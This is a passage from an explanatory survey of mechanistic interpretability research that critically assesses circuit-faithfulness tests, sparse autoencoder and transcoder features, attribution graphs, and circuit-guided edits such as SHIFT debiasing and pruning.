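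Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can diverge in this way. They repeated the comparison with logit differences and probability differences, which gave reversal rates of 16.4% and 17.6% under resampling, compared with 18.0% for KL divergence. Over all three ablations, all three scores were wrong in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, and in 144 of those the loss was at least 5 points. The reversals are therefore not specific to KL divergence. But all three scores are continuous, so each can diverge from a measure that counts only top answers.

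The choice of resampling for the held-out measure matters even more. Resampling stayed fixed there while the ablation used for faithfulness changed, so the jump from 4.4% to 53.4% for greater-than shows that faithfulness under zero ablation is a poor guide to performance under resampling, but not that zero ablation picks the wrong mechanism. If Geng and colleagues had measured held-out performance under zero ablation, resampling might have looked like the unreliable method. They also say that a circuit can match the model's answers under resampling while working differently inside, and they claim only a failure to rank circuits by behaviour, which leaves open whether the method identifies mechanisms.

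### Restoring part of the intact model

Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to what they call context distortion. In a faithfulness test, the circuit's components run normally but receive replaced values from everything outside the circuit. A circuit can then score well because it works with those replacements, even though it reproduces the model less well on other prompts.

To test this, they selected 100 reversed pairs from the search results. In each pair, KL divergence favoured the wrong circuit on both sets of prompts, and that circuit's held-out agreement was at least 0.5 points lower than the other's. They then restored some of the connections outside the circuits to their values from the intact model's run on the same prompt, leaving the circuits and all other replacements unchanged. Finally, they checked whether KL divergence now favoured the circuit with the higher original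 agreement.

They tried up to 50 random selections of connections per pair, ten at each of five sizes. They counted a success only if a selection that corrected the order on the validation prompts also did so on the held-out prompts. This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that had been reversed under resampling.

| Share of receiving components restored | Pairs corrected |
|---|---|
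| 80% | 92 |
| 40% | 87 |
| 20% | 82 |
| 10% | 66 |
| 5% | 60 |

The large restorations are weaker evidence than they appear. Restoring every value outside a circuit would turn it into the full model, so both circuits would have a KL divergence of zero. An 80% restoration brings them close to this point, and the researchers accepted any difference larger than about a millionth. The results at 5% are more convincing because most of the original ablation was still in place. At that level, the first successful selection typically restored the inputs to a single component, over 17 connections.

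Even so, Geng and colleagues didn't try the same search on pairs that faithfulness had ranked correctly, which would have served as a control. If 50 attempts could reverse most of those too, the restorations would show that the order of similar circuits is easy to change, but not that intact values tend to correct it. The restored values may also contain information that neither circuit could compute on its own.

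The experiment shows that the ranking of two unchanged circuits can depend on a few values outside them. When several circuits have nearly equal faithfulness, a researcher therefore has little reason to treat the top one as the right one. It would be better to test them on more prompts and see which edges they share.

### When many circuits pass

The search for the right circuit assumes there is only one. Méloux and colleagues tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) with a network small enough to check every possible circuit. They trained the network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and found 85 different circuits with perfect accuracy.

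They then looked for interpretations of each circuit by matching its neurons to logic gates, such as AND and OR. A gate could describe a neuron if the gate's values were consistent with the neuron's activations. When several gates fitted a neuron, they followed up each one separately. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 across all 85. This is an undercount, because they didn't consider gates spread over several neurons.

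A made-up neuron shows how one set of activations can have several readings.

| Inputs | Activation | Read as OR (true above 0) | Read as AND (true above 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both readings fit everything the neuron does, but they lead to different accounts of what the later neurons compute. Non-linear alignment maps have a similar problem, since they can match a network to almost any algorithm, but here the problem arises with simple gates and single neurons.

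The 85 circuits may not be 85 separate mechanisms, because different circuits can share most of their neurons, and perfect accuracy is a weaker requirement than passing tests of completeness and minimality. XOR also has only four possible inputs, and a task with more varied inputs would rule out many interpretations. However, a larger network would also contain far more possible circuits, too many to check them all.

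In larger networks too, a different circuit can score as well as the known one. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, the circuits that EAP-IG found for the ten InterpBench tasks matched the model's answers at least as often, on average, as the known circuits of the same size. Many of the EAP-IG circuits may contain the same essential connections as the known circuits and differ only in the unimportant ones. The known circuits could contain unimportant connections because Geng and colleagues included every outgoing edge of each component, which for one task raised the number of edges from the 30 listed to 587.

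One reply to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. A researcher who only wants a smaller network that computes XOR can use any of the 85 circuits. If two interpretations predict the same result for every input and intervention she cares about, choosing the wrong one won't mislead her about those results. If their predictions differ, she can run the intervention and reject at least one of them.

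This reply works for claims about what a circuit can do, but not for claims about which mechanism the network uses. The claim that a circuit is enough to compute XOR can be true of all 85. But if the claim is that the network computes XOR by first checking whether both inputs are true, a perfect score for one circuit doesn't support it when another circuit with a different account scores just as well.

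## Predicting the effect of editing part of a circuit

Two circuits can reproduce a model equally well and still imply different effects for the same edit. The most demanding test of a circuit is therefore to predict the specific new output before making the edit. Predicting only that ablating some heads will lower the score is a weak test, because almost any serious damage to the model would lower it. If a researcher correctly predicts that an edit will change the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", damage is an unlikely explanation, because the model could have output any of tens of thousands of other tokens.

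Researchers can make predictions of this kind with interchange interventions, but they have to start with an algorithm and an idea of where its variables are in the network. Heads and neurons are also awkward to edit because they often take part in several unrelated behaviours, and the edit affects all of them. Much of the research on predicting the effects of edits therefore uses smaller nodes, which a second model learns from the network's activations.

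### Learned features as nodes

One explanation for neurons with several unrelated roles is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Researchers try to recover the direction of each feature with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation x as

x = Σ f_i · v_i + b + ε

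Here v_i is the learned direction of feature i, and f_i is its strength on the current input, which is zero for most features. The term b is a constant, and ε is the reconstruction error, the part of x that the autoencoder does not reproduce. Training penalises large errors and large numbers of active features.

A transcoder approximates an MLP layer by predicting the layer's output from its input, using a wider set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Unlike an autoencoder, which describes what an activation contains, a transcoder also indicates how the layer turns earlier features into later ones. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), transcoders for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters did at least as well as autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

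In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used autoencoder features as the nodes of a circuit. Their main task was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "has" or "have" after "The girl that the teacher sees". They estimated each feature's effect from gradients, much as EAP-IG does for edges, and kept the features above a threshold. About 100 features accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 for most of Gemma-2 2B's. When they used neurons as nodes instead, explaining half of the performance took around 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2 2B.

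These figures make the features look somewhat better than they are. The circuits include reconstruction errors as nodes, and one error node can contain far more information than one neuron. Marks and colleagues also left the first third of each circuit out of the test, because early features respond to particular words and the test prompts used different words from the discovery prompts.

A readable label doesn't show that the network uses a feature. The survey of superposition reports that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

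### What the reconstruction leaves out

Reconstruction errors complicate interventions on features. Suppose the network represents "Texas" with a value of 10 along some direction. The autoencoder assigns 7 of this to its Texas feature and leaves 3 in the error. Setting the feature to zero still leaves 3, and if later layers need only 2 to answer "Austin", the answer won't change. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the Texas feature plays no part in the answer.

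A researcher who runs the circuit alone has to decide whether to keep the autoencoder's errors. If she keeps them, the circuit may pass the test because of information that nobody has interpreted. If she removes them, it may fail because the autoencoder is poor, even though the circuit contains the right features. Marks and colleagues tried both. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the models and limited how well any circuit could perform, while removing only those in the attention and MLP layers did less harm.

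Circuits small enough to read can leave out most of the behaviour. For the sentence about the girl and the teacher, Marks and colleagues chose circuits that they could label by hand, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Each had a faithfulness of only 0.21. A researcher could use these circuits to predict which direction an edit will push the output, but she would have little basis for predicting how far.

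*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports even more erratic faithfulness scores for sentences that are ambiguous until a later word settles their structure. One feature circuit in Pythia-70M scored 3.48, while two in Gemma-2 2B scored 0.07 and 0.23. Lowering the threshold for including features brought the scores towards 1, but only circuits with hundreds or thousands of features came close.

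### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a method that deals with the errors differently. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw a separate graph for each prompt. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the input of one MLP layer and can write to the output of that layer and every later one. They then replace all the MLP layers with the transcoder, which gives a replacement model made of more readable parts.

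The replacement model only approximates the original model. Even with the largest transcoder, their top tokens matched on only 50% of prompts, according to *Circuit Tracing*. To explain a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a local version. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* explains that this version adds the reconstruction error back at each layer, so that the MLP outputs are the same as in the original run. It also holds the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from that run.

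With those values fixed, each feature's input is a weighted sum of earlier features, and the researchers can calculate the contribution of each one:

contribution of feature i to feature j = f_i · w_ij

where w_ij is the total weight of all the direct routes from i to j. They do the same for the logits. The result is an attribution graph, in which the edges are these contributions. If a Texas feature has a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 on a feature that promotes "Austin", then removing the Texas feature should lower the second feature's input by 2.

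The local model matches the original on the unedited prompt because the researchers built it to match, so the match is little evidence that it will predict the effect of an edit. The errors they added back come from the unedited run, and an edit can change them in the original model. An edit can also change where heads attend, which the graph treats as fixed. For the IOI task, such a graph would show the Name Mover Heads copying "Mary", but not how the S-Inhibition Heads had directed their attention to that name.

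The transcoder may also skip a step that the network computes. Suppose a network computes b from a in one layer, and c from b in the next. Because a cross-layer feature can write to later layers, the transcoder can produce c directly from a and leave out b. Its outputs would still match the network's, but the graph would wrongly imply that editing b has no effect on c. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model that computes logical functions, and finds that common sparsity penalties can encourage it. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes led to very different explanations of the same behaviour.

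An attribution graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or swap the features in that model and compare the new output with the one the graph predicts.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from Anthropic. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". According to the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to raise the logit of "Austin".

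The model could also get the right answer without representing Texas as a separate step, for example by linking Dallas directly to Austin. Swapping the Texas features for California features tests whether the model uses that step.

| Account | Predicted answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas, then Texas + capital → Austin | Sacramento |
| Dallas → Austin directly | Austin |
| The state features promote words about the state, whatever the question | Any Californian word |

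In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features they had already identified. The model then answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas and asked for a capital, so a direct link from Dallas to Austin can't be the whole explanation. Such a link could still exist alongside the two-step route, since strongly activated California features might outweigh it.

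Setting the new features far above their ordinary values might also make the model answer "Sacramento" in almost any context. A researcher could check for this by making the same swap in a question about the largest city in the state containing Dallas. The model should answer "Los Angeles" if the two-step account is right, but still "Sacramento" if the features simply promote that answer.

It is also unclear how much the graph's edges contribute to the prediction. Someone who knew only that one group of features stands for Texas and another for California could guess "Sacramento" from the labels alone, without seeing any edges. To test whether the edges improve predictions, a researcher would have to compare predictions by people who have seen them with predictions by people who have seen only the labels, ideally on edits whose results are hard to guess.

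We also can't tell from one successful swap how often such predictions hold. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published cases are more favourable than a typical prompt. If a quarter of prompts yield a useful graph and, say, 80% of the predictions from those graphs are right, the method predicts the result correctly for only 20% of all prompts. A fair success rate should therefore include the prompts without a useful graph in the total.

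### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Feature circuits can also guide edits with a practical purpose. Marks and colleagues developed a procedure called SHIFT, which removes a classifier's reliance on information it shouldn't use. They tested it on a classifier that reads a biography and decides whether the person is a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could label every training example correctly by detecting gender.

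The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M or Gemma-2 2B. Marks and colleagues found the features with the largest effect on its accuracy, 67 in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. They inspected each feature by hand, looking at the text that activated it most and the words it promoted. They judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to the profession, such as those that promote female-associated words, and set these features to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear layer on the same biased data.

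If they had judged the features correctly, the classifier's answers should stop depending on gender but still depend on profession. They checked this on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, gender accuracy is how often the answer matches the person's gender, so the ideal is 50%.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
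|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 90.2% | 50.1% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 65.1% | 84.3% |
| Features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 80.8% | 53.7% |
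| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

With retraining, SHIFT did as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any balanced data itself. Accuracy also improved for the groups that the original classifier handled worst. In Gemma, the lowest accuracy for any combination of gender and profession rose from 18.2% to 92.9%.

The concept bottleneck is the most useful comparison because it needs no circuit. It trains a classifier only on how closely the model's activations match a list of concepts. On Gemma, it did better than SHIFT did before retraining. SHIFT's removal of 43 features had also damaged the model's ability to recognise professions, but retraining restored that ability without bringing the bias back.

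The neuron comparison shows why the choice of node matters. Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to pick the neurons most responsible for the gender bias, an advantage SHIFT didn't have. Removing those neurons still worked poorly because they also helped to identify the profession.

The random baseline is weaker evidence. Most autoencoder features are inactive on any given text, so we would expect removing a few dozen at random to do nothing. A harder control would remove random features from within the circuit, or features chosen only because they are more active for one gender. SHIFT also uses the circuit only as a shortlist of features to inspect, and ignores how they are connected. Its success is good evidence that the shortlist contained the right features, but it hardly tests the circuit's edges.

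Some of the other circuits Marks and colleagues found would allow a test of the connections. In Pythia-70M, one feature detects a pattern such as "A3 … A" and copies information from the "3". A second feature, for succession, turns this into a prediction of "4". If that account is right, suppressing only the succession feature should change the answer from "4" to "3", whereas general damage would produce no particular number.

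### Edits chosen with and without a circuit

Fact editing was an early test of whether knowing which part of a network produces a behaviour helps researchers change it. Kevin Meng and colleagues' restoration experiments had pointed to the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, so they edited individual facts by changing the weights of one such layer. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm the location, but in 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that the restoration results barely predicted which layer was best to edit. They could often change a fact just as well in layers where restoration had little effect.

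The two results are compatible. Restoration measures which activations carry a fact in an ordinary run, while the success of an edit depends on where new weights can override that fact. An edit can work at many places in the network, and the best place need not be where restoration has the largest effect.

More recent experiments compare circuits with other ways of choosing what to edit. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe CircuitKIT, a software library that can find a circuit, test it, and use the same circuit for an edit. Their editing experiments use runs from their larger audit, *Faithfulness is not actionability*.

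The first experiment pruned 30% of the attention heads and MLP blocks in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Different methods ranked these components, and the lowest-ranked ones were set to zero. If a circuit contains what the model needs for a task, removing the other components should do little harm. The task was BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Before pruning, the model had an accuracy of 75.5% on BoolQ and a perplexity of 11.05, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text.

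| Ranking method | Based on a circuit search | Accuracy retained | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor (gradient of the loss) | No | 102.7% | 94 |
| IBCircuit | Yes | 98.6% | 156 |
| EAP-GP | Yes | 92.7% | 56 |
| EAP | Yes | 86.6% | 90 |
| EAP-IG | Yes | 57.1% | 36 |
| Random | No | 51.9% | 340,000 |
| CD-T | Yes | 50.2% | 1,407 |
| Magnitude (size of the weights) | No | 50.1% | 3,335 |
| Wanda (also based on weights) | No | 50.1% | 13,000 |

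IBCircuit, which uses gradient descent to learn what to keep in the circuit, was the best of the five circuit methods. It came close to the best method overall, but that method needed no circuit. Two of the circuit methods did about as badly as random choice or only slightly better.

The percentages make the results look better than they are. About 62% of the answers in BoolQ's standard evaluation set are "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would retain 82% of the original accuracy, and one that always answered "no" would retain 50%. EAP's 86.6% is therefore not far above the result of always answering "yes", and the methods at the bottom of the table may have left a model that answers "no" to everything.

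A circuit's faithfulness was also a poor guide to how much accuracy would remain after pruning. Across the ten ranking methods in this part of the audit, faithfulness under patching and retained accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.78, so methods that selected more faithful circuits tended to retain less accuracy. Seth and colleagues warn that this result comes from one model, one task and one random seed, and the correlation changed sign on other tasks. One possible reason is that pruning removes whatever the two prompts share, which patching preserves.

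The second experiment used quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory. Each method selected which components to keep at higher precision. Faithfulness under ablation significantly predicted how much accuracy the model retained (r = 0.73, p = 0.031), but faithfulness under patching did not (r = 0.23). Seth and colleagues suggest that zero ablation resembles the damage from quantisation more closely than patching does. With only nine methods and three correlations tested, the ablation result would not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction.

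In the third experiment, they trained Llama further on 500 BoolQ questions but allowed only 30% of its components to change. The best circuit method reached 69.7% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for a random 30%, a difference of nine questions out of 300. Over 16 combinations of method and model, circuit selection scored an average of 0.1 percentage points lower than random selection, so choosing components with a circuit made no difference to accuracy. Restricting the training did help preserve the model's general ability. Perplexity stayed between 11.6 and 14.1 with either kind of selection, but rose to between 14.2 and 22.0 when all the weights could change.

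Pruning removes components permanently, so ranking them badly does lasting damage. Further training can build a new solution in any components it is allowed to change, so the location of the original mechanism matters much less. Knowing the circuit is therefore most likely to help with an edit that relies on the existing mechanism, such as suppressing a feature, and less likely to help with one that can replace it.

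### When the edit and the circuit disagree

An edit can produce the predicted answer even if the proposed circuit is wrong. The simplest case is an edit close to the output. If a researcher adds a large constant to the logit of "Sacramento", the model will answer "Sacramento" to the question about Dallas, however it normally computes the answer. It will also give that answer to questions about France, so she can detect the problem by testing prompts whose answers shouldn't change.

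Several sets of components may also produce the same change. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) describes a single edit to the weights of selected neurons that makes a language model refuse harmful requests without losing accuracy on harmless ones. Two methods for selecting the neurons shared only a small fraction of their top choices, yet both edits worked. Editing random neurons from the same layers didn't work, so the choice of neurons mattered. But the two selected sets can't both be the only neurons responsible for refusal.

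Conversely, an edit can fail even though the circuit is right. Backup heads may restore the old answer, or enough of the old information may remain in the reconstruction error to produce it. The component may also have other functions, like the neurons that helped the classifier identify both gender and profession, so the edit removes the targeted behaviour but damages something else. Before rejecting the circuit, the researcher can check whether the edited activation reached the later components in the claimed way, and whether they responded as she predicted. If the Texas features are gone but the "Austin" features haven't weakened, the problem lies between those two sets of features.

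The kind of edit can even reverse the result. Seth and colleagues found a circuit for refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on a task where the model should answer "No" to harmful requests and "Yes" to harmless ones. They scored it by the logit of "No" minus the logit of "Yes". When they replaced everything outside the circuit with values from a harmless request, the circuit recovered 85% of the difference in score between the two kinds of request. When they set everything outside it to zero instead, the score on harmful requests fell to −1.55, so the model preferred "Yes", although someone predicting from the first result would have expected it to still refuse.
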